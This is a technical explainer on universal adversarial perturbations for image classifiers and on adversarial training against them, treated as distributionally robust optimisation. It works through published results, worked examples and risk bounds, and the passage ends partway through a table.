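# Adversarial training against universal perturbations as distributionally robust optimisation

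## What is a universal perturbation, and how does defending against it differ from ordinary adversarial training?

A universal perturbation is one small, fixed change that makes a machine-learning model fail on most of the inputs it is added to. The standard example is a faint pattern of pixel changes that makes an image classifier name the wrong object in almost any photograph, though the photograph looks much the same to a person. Adversarial training against universal perturbations builds this attack into the training process. As the model learns, an algorithm looks for the single change that currently does the most damage on average, and training adjusts the model to perform well despite it. The method can also be understood as distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares for the worst of a set of possible data distributions.

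### Classifiers, loss and perturbations

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, represented as a list of pixel values between 0 and 255, and returns a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the classifier's parameters θ, which in a modern network are millions of adjustable numbers. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model does on an input x whose correct label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is near zero when the model gives the correct label a probability near 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The expected loss, or risk, is the average of L over the distribution D of input-label pairs. This average is called the clean risk when the inputs are unmodified.

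The gradient of the loss lists the rate at which the loss changes as each number it depends on increases. Stochastic gradient descent trains a model by computing the gradient with respect to the parameters on a small batch of examples, then moving every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the pixels instead and use it to change the image so that the loss rises.

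A perturbation δ is a change added to an input x, so that the model receives x + δ. The budget ε limits its size. Most experiments limit the largest change to any pixel (the ℓ∞ norm), so at ε = 8 no pixel value may change by more than 8. Some limit the Euclidean length of δ (the ℓ2 norm). For a per-input perturbation, the adversary sees each input and tailors δ to it. For a universal perturbation, the adversary must choose δ without seeing the individual input and add the same δ to every input. The fooling ratio is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when δ is added. It doesn't depend on the correct label, which is one reason later work often reports accuracy instead.

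### The discovery and the first attempted repair

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such perturbations exist for the leading image classifiers of the time. Earlier attacks had to solve a new optimisation problem for every image. The paper's algorithm starts from δ = 0 and works through a set of images. Whenever the current δ fails to fool the classifier on an image, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would move the image across the decision boundary, the surface in image space at which the predicted label switches. It adds this change to δ and brings the result back within the budget before going on to the next image. It repeats passes through the set until the fooling ratio reaches a target.

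The team ran this algorithm on 10,000 training images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a budget of 10. On 50,000 images the algorithm had not used, the fooling ratio ranged from 77.8% for the network VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F, and was 84.0% for ResNet-152, the deepest of the six networks. On CaffeNet, another of the six, a universal perturbation under an ℓ2 limit fooled about 85% of images, while random vectors of the same length fooled only 10%. With only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, the algorithm produced a perturbation that fooled over 30% of unseen images on GoogLeNet. Perturbations that the team made for one network fooled the other five 39% to 74% of the time, so an attacker may not need access to the target network.

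The obvious defence is to train the network on perturbed images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on VGG-F. They computed ten universal perturbations in advance, added one at random to each training image with probability one half, and trained for five more passes through the data. When they ran the attack again on the retrained network, the fooling ratio had dropped from 93.7% to 76.2%. They repeated this with ten new perturbations and the ratio was 80.0%; further rounds never improved on 76.2%. The network had gained some resistance to the old perturbations, but the algorithm could still find new ones.

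### Why an attacker might have only one perturbation

An adversary who can tailor δ to each input always does at least as well as one who must use the same δ for every input, so the universal case matters only where something prevents tailoring. A sticker on a camera lens is one example. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small dots on transparent film and fixed the film over a lens. Each dot appears in the picture as a faint translucent blur, easy to mistake for dust. The attacker must choose the dots in advance, and the sticker then adds the same pattern to every frame, regardless of the scene or viewing angle.

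To keep the attack physically possible, the three researchers first photographed scenes with and without a printed dot and fitted a mathematical model of the blur to the pairs of photographs. They then searched for the combination of dot positions and ten printable colours that most often turned one class into another. In a 1,000-frame video of a computer keyboard, seen through a six-dot sticker, the classifier labelled 271 frames "keyboard" and 548 "mouse", the attacker's choice. Across five such pairings, it gave the target label in about half of all frames and the correct one in 27%. The stickers are universal only in a limited sense, because each targets one class of object. The dots also blend with the pixels beneath them, whereas δ in the standard definition is added to the image.

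Timing can impose the same restriction as optics. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) describes attackers who cannot run an optimisation on the spot, or who will choose the object to disguise only once they are in the field. Researchers have since extended the concern from classifiers to object detection and image segmentation. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers a patch placed on roadside infrastructure by an attacker who does not know which model a passing car runs. Nobody had yet evaluated universal attacks on driving systems that use vision-language models.

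In their survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) distinguish white-box attackers, who have access to the model, from black-box attackers, who know neither its parameters nor its architecture. They also distinguish untargeted attacks, which aim to cause any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which aim to cause a particular one. Defences against universal perturbations mostly assume a white-box, untargeted attacker who has sample data, picks one perturbation δ within the budget and cannot change it afterwards.

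### Why one change can fool most images

One explanation for why universal perturbations work is geometric. For any image, the shortest perturbation that changes the label points toward the nearest part of the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected these perturbations for many images and found that most lie in a small subspace, which means that the boundary has a similar orientation near different images. A random vector from the subspace's 100 leading directions changed the predicted label of 38% of new images, compared with 10% for unrestricted random vectors.

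Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that if the boundary is locally flat and its orientations share m dimensions, a universal perturbation δ exists with a length of order √m. This theorem counts an image as fooling the classifier if either δ or −δ changes its label. In deep networks, m is too large for this result to explain why real universal perturbations are so small. Their second theorem assumes that the boundary bends round the images along certain shared directions, so that a sideways step crosses it sooner than it would cross a flat surface. A universal perturbation then exists with a length of roughly 1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ, which shrinks as the curvature increases. Here κ is a lower bound on the curvature, and the unit of length is the distance from an image to the boundary.

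The theorem implies that almost any vector drawn from the shared curved directions should act as a universal perturbation. The team estimated those directions for a small network, LeNet, using 100 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Random vectors drawn from them fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images. On this account, the fine-tuning failed because ten perturbations cover only a few of the available directions. Suppressing the whole subspace during training would test this by showing whether universal perturbations disappear, but the team left that to future work.

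The other explanation is that the perturbation carries a signal that the network uses as evidence for some class. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, connected this to the geometry. They computed the curved directions separately for each class and found that a step along one of them pushes almost any image towards the same class. In their CIFAR-10 example, adding mild diamond striping makes the network classify a deer as a frog, and the effect depends little on the original image. The networks also use these directions to classify images correctly, so Jetley and colleagues concluded that suppressing them must reduce accuracy.

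In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) fed a network the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and compared the resulting class scores. With a targeted universal perturbation, the scores for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the image. The perturbation dominated less when it was untargeted. With per-input perturbations, the scores for the sum matched those for the image more closely, and the perturbation had its effect only in combination with that particular image. This explanation seems largely compatible with the earlier one, which describes where the vulnerable directions lie, while this one describes how moving along them changes the scores. Neither settles the question. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between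 Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial vulnerability in general to networks representing more features than they have dimensions, so that features overlap and a perturbation can exploit the interference.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, measured how much real information about the class targeted perturbations carry, mainly on a ten-class version of ImageNet. Universal perturbations look far more sensible to humans than per-input ones. When enlarged, they show fragments of birds, cat heads or car outlines, and when the team cut out random patches, the most effective were also the most recognisable. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, while per-input perturbations fell to the chance level of 10% after a shift of more than eight pixels.

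In the training experiment, Park and colleagues gave each image a random new label, added a perturbation aimed at that label, and trained a fresh network on the result, so that only the perturbation predicted the label. Networks trained on per-input perturbations classified 74.5% of normal test images correctly, compared with 23.2% for those trained on universal perturbations. The universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks. When the team varied how many images had to share a perturbation, test accuracy stayed near 57% for groups of eight, then dropped to 34.3% at sixteen and 21.8% at thirty-two. So a universal perturbation resembles the target class and fools the network under attack, but it contains rather little that helps a new network recognise the class.

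### Ordinary adversarial training

The fine-tuning test failed with perturbations fixed in advance, and the standard remedy is to recompute the attack continually as the model changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this its usual form, for per-input perturbations. Their attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite the name climbs the loss when an attacker uses it. For one image x with label y it runs as follows:

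1. Start at a random point x₀ within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point xₜ.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its slope.
4. Project: pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε from x. That step would be optimal if the loss were linear in the pixels.

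Adversarial training wraps this attack in a normal training loop. For each batch, it runs PGD on every image with the parameters fixed, then takes one descent step using the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the perturbed images. This step might not lower the worst-case loss, because changing θ also changes the worst perturbations. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, says that the gradient at an exact maximiser gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss when the loss is continuously differentiable. Neural networks violate that condition and PGD finds only approximate maximisers, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks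 will not do much better, though it cannot exclude a rare, much worse perturbation. The strength of the attack used in training also matters, since networks they trained on FGSM images at large budgets had no resistance to PGD.

In 2017, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 and seven steps of size 2 during training, their network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with normal training. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 models keep between 27% and 64% accuracy at the same budget under AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks. Their clean accuracy is still 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower than that of directly matched, normally trained models.

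### What changes when the perturbation is universal

A model that withstands every per-input perturbation within a budget also withstands every universal one within that budget, because a universal attacker must use the same perturbation on every input. Ordinary adversarial training is therefore already a defence against universal perturbations, and the case for a separate method depends on the drawbacks of ordinary training. Ordinary training finds the worst perturbation for each input and averages the resulting losses, while universal training finds the single perturbation that maximises the average loss across inputs.

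Shafahi and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 at budget 8, using wide residual networks and a universal attack of their own.

| Training | Accuracy under universal attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.2% | 95.2% |
| Per-input, with PGD | 86.1% | 87.25% |
| Universal | 91.8% | 93.5% |

The PGD-trained network loses only about one point to the universal attack. Most of its deficit comes from the eight points of clean accuracy it gave up to resist an adversary who sees each image. Universal training lowers clean accuracy by less than two points. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that universal perturbations exploit less of the signal that helps a model generalise, so a model has less to lose by ignoring them. Their experiments did not test defences, however. The accuracies under attack come from one attack method, and a stronger one could lower them.

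Defending against universal perturbations can also take less computation than ordinary adversarial training. Seven-step PGD needs seven extra gradient computations for every batch. Shafahi and colleagues instead keep one δ across batches and update it once per batch, which takes about twice the computation of normal training. The difference matters most on large datasets. Universal attacks on ImageNet typically use a perturbation budget of 10, while a per-input budget of 2 is often enough to severely degrade an undefended network. Shafahi and colleagues could not train ImageNet models to resist per-input attacks with a budget of 10. The ImageNet comparison in *VanillaBench* still uses a per-input budget of 4.

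## What exactly does the saddle-point objective minimise and maximise?

Adversarial training against universal perturbations is an attempt to solve one optimisation problem:

min over θ of max over δ of E[ L(θ, A(x, δ, r), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, (x, y) ∼ D and r ∼ R

Training seeks the model parameters θ that minimise the largest average loss an adversary can cause with one perturbation δ within the budget ε. The data distribution D supplies an input x and its correct label y. The randomness distribution R supplies r, which stands for everything else left to chance, such as where a sticker appears in the picture. The function A combines x, δ and r into the input that the model receives. For a plain universal perturbation, A(x, δ, r) is x + δ and r has no effect. L is the model's loss on that input, and E averages this loss over all draws of x, y and r.

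The adversary must choose δ before x, y and r are drawn at random. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, for example, give the adversary samples from D but not the inputs to which δ will be applied. Similarly, the adversary may know the distribution R but not the value of r that will be drawn from it. A single δ therefore has to do well on average across the draws.

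Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, wrote the objective in this general form, with r explicit. The name "saddle point" comes from Mądry and colleagues, who used it for the per-input version and traced such problems back to the statistician Abraham Wald. At a saddle point, a surface curves upwards in one direction (here, as θ changes) and downwards in another (as δ changes). Minimising a maximum makes sense whether or not the surface has such a point.

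### An average loss over a particular distribution

The adversary maximises average loss, which is only a proxy for the number of errors. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a single image can dominate the average. Suppose one perturbation leaves nine images out of ten with a loss near zero but lowers the probability of the correct label on the tenth to 10⁻¹⁰. The average loss is about 2.3. If another perturbation makes the model misclassify all ten images, with the correct label at a probability of 0.2 each time, the average loss is only about 1.6. The adversary would therefore choose the first perturbation, even though it causes one error rather than ten.

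Shafahi et al. and Mummadi et al. independently fixed this by capping the loss on each image. Mummadi et al. set the cap at −log 0.2, so the adversary gains nothing by pushing the probability of the correct label below 0.2. With that cap, the two perturbations in the example score 0.16 and 1.6.

The result also depends on what D contains. Li, Schmidt and Kolter designed each of their camera stickers against one class of object. If D covers the 1,000 classes of ImageNet equally, a sticker that makes the model classify every keyboard as a mouse and affects nothing else raises the average error by 0.1 percentage points, so training on this objective would put almost no weight on preventing it. To defend against such an attack, one would have to restrict D to the class under threat or give that class more weight.

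The expectation over D can't be computed directly, so Shafahi and colleagues replaced it with an average over N training images. The attack in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) also starts from a training average, but its y is the model's predicted label for the clean image, which may be wrong. Such an objective, like the fooling ratio, rewards changed predictions. Training a model requires y to be the correct label, because a model's predictions can be stable under δ and still be wrong.

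### What the random draw can stand for

Most of the best-known papers on universal perturbations average over data only, including those by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (the original work), Shafahi and colleagues (in their training objective), and Mummadi and colleagues (in the risks they define). Their objectives are the special case of the full objective in which r is fixed.

Adversarial patches make r necessary. A patch replaces a small region of the image with pixels of the attacker's choice, and the change need not be faint. An attacker who leaves a printed sticker on a table can't control its position, size or angle in someone else's photograph. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, therefore optimised one patch over many images, with a random location, scale and rotation each time, to maximise the average log-probability of a target class. In their demonstration,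 the network VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced averaging over random transformations, named it Expectation over Transformation (EOT), and used it to make physical objects that fool classifiers from many viewpoints. Brown and colleagues also averaged over images, so the patch works against any background.

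*Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues, 2018) extends the random patch to training. For each image, the procedure samples a location, an angle and a rescaling factor, which together make up r, then transforms the patch accordingly and lays it over the image. Because this operation is differentiable, gradient ascent can update the patch to raise the loss, using the average gradient over images and placements, while the classifier learns to lower the same loss. For plain universal perturbations, the paper averages over the data alone.

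R can also depend on the input. When Metzen and colleagues trained a traffic-light detector, they placed a 64-by-64-pixel patch at random in each 1280-by-704-pixel image but never let it cover a labelled traffic light, so the available positions varied from image to image. This matches an attacker who can put up a poster near a junction but can't climb the signal. The resulting risk doesn't measure the effect of a patch stuck over the light itself.

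Whether placement belongs to r depends on the attacker. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (2020), the adversary chooses both the position and the content of the patch, separately for each image. Giving the adversary control of a random variable such as position cannot lower the risk, because the worst value does at least as much damage as the average one.

A random transformation can alter the perturbation as well as move it. Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, considered how weather changes the contrast of stickers on a lens and how sounds pick up noise on the way to a microphone. In their image experiments, r transforms δ before δ is added to the image, using a random combination of rotation, scaling, shearing, translation and changes in brightness and contrast. Increasing the contrast can push a perturbation over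 the budget ε, so Xu and Singh counted only the transformed versions that stay within it.

They also measured success by the share of transformations under which the perturbation fools more than a set proportion γ of inputs, rather than by the average over r. Suppose one perturbation fools 60% of inputs under every rotation, while another fools all inputs under 60% of rotations and none under the rest. Both average 60%, so the saddle-point objective gives them the same value. With γ at 80%, the first scores zero and the second 60%. An attacker who gets one attempt and needs it to fool nearly all inputs would prefer the second.

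The model itself can also be random, in which case r enters through L rather than A. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), the system draws one of several classifiers for each prediction, with fixed probabilities. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) covers models that output a probability distribution and then sample a label from it. The loss is the probability that the sampled label is wrong, which the adversary maximises. *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) adds fresh Gaussian noise to the input on every pass through the network. All three papers concern per-input perturbations, but the same r can appear in the universal objective.

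### Three risks and their order

With r left out for the moment, three quantities describe how a model with parameters θ performs:

- Clean risk: E[ L(θ, x, y) ]
- Universal risk: max over δ of E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
- Per-input adversarial risk: E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The last two differ only in whether the maximum stands outside the expectation (one δ for all inputs) or inside it (one for each).

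Mummadi and colleagues proved that clean risk ≤ universal risk ≤ per-input risk for every θ, provided that the adversary may choose δ = 0. The universal risk is at least the clean risk because choosing δ = 0 gives the clean risk. It is at most the per-input risk because a per-input adversary can apply the worst universal perturbation to every input. The universal and per-input risks are equal only if a single δ is the worst choice for almost every input.

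Patches don't meet the condition on δ = 0, because a patch always covers something and the adversary can't leave the input unchanged. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out a worst patch that is harmless or even helpful, though in practice the worst patch does plenty of harm.

These inequalities show that normal training minimises a lower bound on the universal risk. This gives no protection, since the universal risk can be high while the bound is near zero. Ordinary adversarial training minimises an upper bound, so its protection carries over to universal perturbations. Sharing a perturbation within small groups of inputs gives a tighter upper bound. Many implementations minimise a weighted average, σ times the per-input risk plus 1 − σ times the clean risk. This average may be above or below the universal risk, so a low average doesn't show that the universal risk is equally low.

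### A worked example

Suppose each input is a single number x. Three quarters of the data have x = +1 and the label "positive", and one quarter have x = −1 and the label "negative". The classifier predicts the sign of x, and the budget is 1.5. The loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so each risk is an error rate.

The clean error is 0. The universal perturbation δ = −1.5 moves the positives to −0.5, where the classifier gets them wrong, and the negatives to −2.5, where it is still right, so the error is 0.75. With δ = +1.5, only the negatives cross zero, and the error is 0.25. No single δ can push both groups across zero, so the universal error is 0.75. A per-input adversary can subtract 1.5 from the positives and add 1.5 to the negatives, which gives an error of 1.

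The outer minimisation chooses among classifiers. If training moves the threshold from 0 to −0.6, the clean error remains 0, but δ = −1.5 now leaves the positives on the correct side. The adversary's best option is then to push the negatives over the threshold, for an error of 0.25. No deterministic classifier can do better, because the adversary can move the positives onto x = 0 with δ = −1, or the negatives with δ = +1, and the classifier has to give that point a single label. Labelling it "negative" allows an error of at least 0.75, and labelling it "positive" allows at least 0.25. Minimising an average allows the best solution to protect the majority completely while leaving every negative exposed to the same perturbation.

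### Whether the adversary sees the draw

Return to the classifier that predicts the sign of x, and add a source of randomness: a fair coin decides whether the sign of δ flips before it reaches the inputs. If the adversary can't see the coin, a perturbation of size 1.5 hits the positives half the time and the negatives half the time, so the universal error is (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5. If the adversary sees the coin before choosing, they can pick the sign that always sends the inputs downwards, and the error returns to 0.75. The same coin affects a per-input adversary too:

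| Adversary | No coin | Coin hidden | Coin visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Per-input | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The general rule extends the order of the risks. Let every maximum be over δ, and write Eₓ for the average over data, Eᵣ for the average over r, and E for the average over both. Then, if r is independent of the data,

max E[L] ≤ Eᵣ[ max Eₓ[L] ] ≤ E[ max L ]

On the left, the adversary sees neither r nor the input. In the middle, it sees r and picks one δ for all inputs. On the right, it sees both r and the input. Extra information can't hurt the adversary, because it can ignore the information and repeat its earlier choice. In the example, the three values are 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

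An adversary might also see the input but not r. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) defines a risk of this kind. For each input, the adversary picks one distribution from a permitted set, and the perturbed input is then drawn at random from it. The value again lies between the two ends of the chain, but it can be above or below the middle term. With the coin, an adversary that sees only the input gains nothing and stays at 0.5, while one that sees only r reaches 0.75. Without the coin, a per-input adversary reaches 1 and a universal one stays at 0.75.

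Randomising the model helps only if the adversary doesn't know the draw when choosing δ. Suppose the classifier in the example draws its threshold at random, using −0.6 with probability 3/4 and +0.6 with probability 1/4. The clean error is still 0. A large positive δ makes the model misclassify the negatives whenever the threshold is −0.6, and a large negative δ makes it misclassify the positives whenever the threshold is +0.6. Either way, the error is 3/4 × 1/4, or about 0.19, which is lower than the best deterministic classifier's 0.25. But if the adversary learns the threshold before choosing δ, the error is 0.375, which is worse than the deterministic classifier's. The paper on randomised ensembles calls it crucial that the draw of the classifier is independent of the input, so that no adversary can tamper with it.

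Ye and colleagues calculated how much hiding the noise from the adversary reduces the damage when the budget ε is small enough for the loss to be roughly linear. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels for one draw of the noise, and let ‖·‖₁ be the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. An adversary who must use the same perturbation for every draw can raise the average loss by at most ε‖E g‖₁, while one who can fit a new perturbation to each draw can raise it by up to ε E‖g‖₁. For example, suppose an image has two pixels and there are two equally likely draws, with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1). The gradients agree on the first pixel and cancel on the second, so the best single perturbation raises the average loss by ε, half the 2ε that fitted perturbations achieve.

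Ye and colleagues found that, after training, the gradients for different noise draws were nearly orthogonal (at right angles). Orthogonality alone doesn't show that the noise helps. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, yet both formulas give ε, because an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can change both pixels at once.

Their experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-10, against per-input attacks with a budget of 8, one version of their network kept 70.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with the noise on and 37.4% with the noise off. Switching the noise off isn't quite the same as revealing it, since they had trained the network to expect noise. The 70.0% may also be too high. An adversary attacking a noisy model has to estimate the average gradient from a limited number of draws of the noise, K, and the expected squared error of this estimate shrinks only as 1/K. This version's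 accuracy fell as the attacker took more draws, so some of the apparent robustness came from the attacker's sampling error.

Hidden randomness may not be necessary even where it helps. Ahmadi and colleagues gave a general technique for making a randomised classifier deterministic while preserving its robustness. In their experiments on one published defence, the deterministic version was more robust against various attacks.

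### Estimating the expectation without changing the problem

The universal problem takes a lot of computation because the expectation is inside the maximum. A per-input attack needs the gradient at one image, whereas a universal attack needs the gradient averaged over many images and many values of r. The optimal δ also changes whenever θ does, so an exact method would have to repeat the search at every training step. Metzen and colleagues call direct minimisation intractable for this reason.

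If an algorithm optimises δ on only a few sampled pairs of x and r to save computation, δ fits those particular pairs. The loss it reaches on them is, on average, at least as high as the true universal risk, because the maximum over δ is taken inside the expectation over samples. With a sample of one pair, the algorithm in effect solves the right-hand problem in the chain, in which the adversary sees everything. When Metzen and colleagues evaluate a finished model, they draw new images, labels and placements at every step of the attack so that δ can't fit any one set.

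During training they accept the bias. Their method, meta adversarial training, keeps a large collection of patches and adapts one to each training image. It uses the same image and placement for every adaptation step and for the update of θ that follows, because fresh draws would make the gradients noisier. The adapted patch therefore partly overfits to that image and placement. They expected this effect to be weak with ten steps or fewer, and reported that in their experience the lower noise more than made up for it.

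Xu and Singh calculated how many draws of r an attacker needs to estimate the share of transformations under which a perturbation succeeds. To estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, 738 independent draws are enough, provided that the transformed perturbations follow a well-defined probability distribution the attacker can sample from. Uniform random noise meets this condition, but the guarantee doesn't cover their experiments with rotation, contrast changes and similar transformations. The attacker must also fix the perturbation before making the draws, rather than optimise it on them.

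Some training methods deliberately let the adversary partly choose r. Before adapting a patch, Metzen and colleagues draw five random combinations of patch and placement and keep the one with the highest loss. This moves training away from the average over R and towards the worst case. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, the resulting model had 53% accuracy under the strongest of their patch attacks and 59% on clean images, compared with 48% and 58% when they used a single random combination. Training against a somewhat stronger adversary than the objective specifies thus gave better results on the objective itself, though the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing a worse placement and how much from choosing a worse patch.

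## In what sense is this distributionally robust optimisation?

Adding δ to every input shifts the data distribution D, so searching for the worst universal perturbation is the same as searching for the worst shifted copy of D. Universal adversarial training is therefore a case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises expected loss under the worst distribution in a stated set. The equivalence is exact, but it has limited practical value because most DRO methods for neural networks use a far larger set of distributions than the shifted copies of D, and their guarantees only partly apply here.

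### Ambiguity sets and Wasserstein distance

A DRO problem has the form

min over θ of max over Q in 𝒬 of E[ L(θ, x, y) ], with (x, y) ∼ Q

where 𝒬, the ambiguity set, contains the distributions against which the model should perform well. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, present this as a blend of two older approaches. Stochastic programming minimises expected loss under one known distribution, and its solutions can be sensitive to mistakes about that distribution. Robust optimisation drops probabilities altogether and prepares for the worst single outcome, which can be overly cautious. They trace DRO to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should buy when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

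Scarf's ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance, including some very implausible ones. More recent work often uses all distributions within a chosen radius of a reference distribution, usually that of the training data. A larger radius protects the model against more distributions, and at radius zero the problem becomes ordinary training.

Wasserstein distance is a natural choice for perturbed images because it measures how far probability mass has to travel. A transport plan, or coupling, specifies how much mass goes from each point of one distribution to each point of the other. For a distance d between points, the Wasserstein distance of order p is

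W_p(P, Q) = ( min over plans of E[ d(z, z′)ᵖ ] )^(1/p)

Suppose half the data sit at 0 and half at 1, and the target distribution has half at 1 and half at 2. One plan moves everything by 1. Another leaves the mass at 1 alone and moves the mass at 0 to 2. Both plans have an average distance of 1, but the average squared distance is 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Higher-order Wasserstein distances penalise long moves more heavily, and in the limit only the longest move counts. The infinity-Wasserstein distance W∞ is the smallest length such that some plan moves essentially no mass further than that. For labelled data, the usual convention treats points with different labels as infinitely far apart, so only the inputs can move.

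### Where the shifted copies lie

Let D_δ be the distribution of (x + δ, y). The universal risk is the largest expected loss under any D_δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so the ambiguity set consists of the translations of D by at most ε. For a general perturbation, the distribution of (A(x, δ, r), y) replaces D_δ. The problem is still DRO, but the distributions in the set are no longer translations of D when A pastes a patch or rotates an image.

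The Wasserstein distance between D and D_δ is exactly ‖δ‖ for every order p. Moving every input by δ is a transport plan in which each displacement has length ‖δ‖. No plan gives a smaller distance, because the average displacement must be δ, and the average length of the displacements is at least the length of their average. Every translation with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε therefore lies inside the W∞ ball of radius ε around D.

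This ball corresponds to the per-input adversary. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) explains that two distributions are within ε in W∞ if and only if some coupling keeps each input within ε of its perturbed version with probability 1, which is what a per-input adversary with budget ε can do. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves that the per-input risk equals the worst expected loss over the ball if the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values. Some such condition is necessary because, as Pydi and Jog show, a classifier's decision regions can be so irregular that the expected worst-case loss is undefined. Real networks with cross-entropy loss don't cause this problem.

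The W∞ ball contains much more than translations. In the earlier sign classifier example, the per-input adversary moves the inputs at +1 down and those at −1 up. No input moves more than the budget of 1.5, so the resulting distribution lies in the ball, but a translation can't move the two groups in opposite directions.

### The worst independent noise

Against a fixed model, an adversary gains nothing by drawing δ at random, independently of x, y and r. If δ comes from a distribution μ on perturbations within the budget, the expected loss is the average over μ of the losses that each fixed δ would cause. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the adversary can do no better than always using a worst δ. Randomisation by the classifier is a separate matter. For instance, the hidden coin flip in the sign-classifier example only weakened the universal adversary.

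The ambiguity set can therefore grow to include every distribution that results from adding independent noise of size at most ε, without changing the universal risk. The universal adversary can also be seen as adding the worst noise that is independent of the input and label, whereas the per-input adversary's noise may depend on them. Training on images with random pixel noise uses just one distribution from the enlarged set, usually a mild one, since random vectors fool far fewer images than universal perturbations of the same length.

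### What dependence on the input is worth

For linear regression with squared loss, we can calculate exactly how much the per-input adversary gains. The model predicts w·x, and the residual is e = y − w·x. A perturbation δ changes the prediction by s = w·δ, so the loss becomes (e − s)². Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, s can take any value between −c and c, where c = ε‖w‖₁. Adding ε to each input coordinate with a positive weight and subtracting ε from each with a negative weight gives s = c.

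The universal adversary must use the same s for every input:

E[(e − s)²] = E[e²] − 2s E[e] + s²

If the residuals have zero mean, the middle term is zero and the worst choice is s = c or s = −c, so the universal risk is E[e²] + c².

The per-input adversary picks the sign of s to increase the magnitude of each residual, so each loss becomes (|e| + c)². The per-input risk is therefore E[e²] + 2cE|e| + c². If the residuals are +1 and −1 equally often and c = 0.5, the clean, universal and per-input risks are 1, 1.25 and 2.25.

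Treating s as random noise explains the gap. The expected loss is then E[e²] − 2E[es] + E[s²]. If s is independent of the residual e, E[es] equals E[e]E[s], which is zero here, so the noise adds only E[s²], its variance plus its squared mean. The per-input adversary's extra loss, 2cE|e|, comes entirely from correlating s with e.

Balls of finite order allow a still stronger adversary, because they limit only an average over the inputs. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* also proves that the worst-case risk over a finite-order ball is at least the risk over the W∞ ball of the same radius. In the sign classifier example, with the budget now 0.5, no input can reach zero, so the universal and per-input errors are both 0. An adversary with a W₂ radius of 0.5 can move almost a quarter of the inputs just over 1 unit, across the threshold, and leave the rest alone.

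In the regression example, this adversary is constrained by E[‖δ‖²] ≤ ε². Its best strategy is to make s proportional to −e, so the largest residuals get the largest perturbations. The table also includes a second case, in which e is 3 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. As before, c is 0.5 and the residuals have mean zero.

| Adversary | Worst expected loss | e = ±1 | e = 3 or −1 |
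|---|---|---|---|
| None | E[e²] | 1 | 3 |
| Universal | E[e²] + c² | 1.25 | 3.25 |
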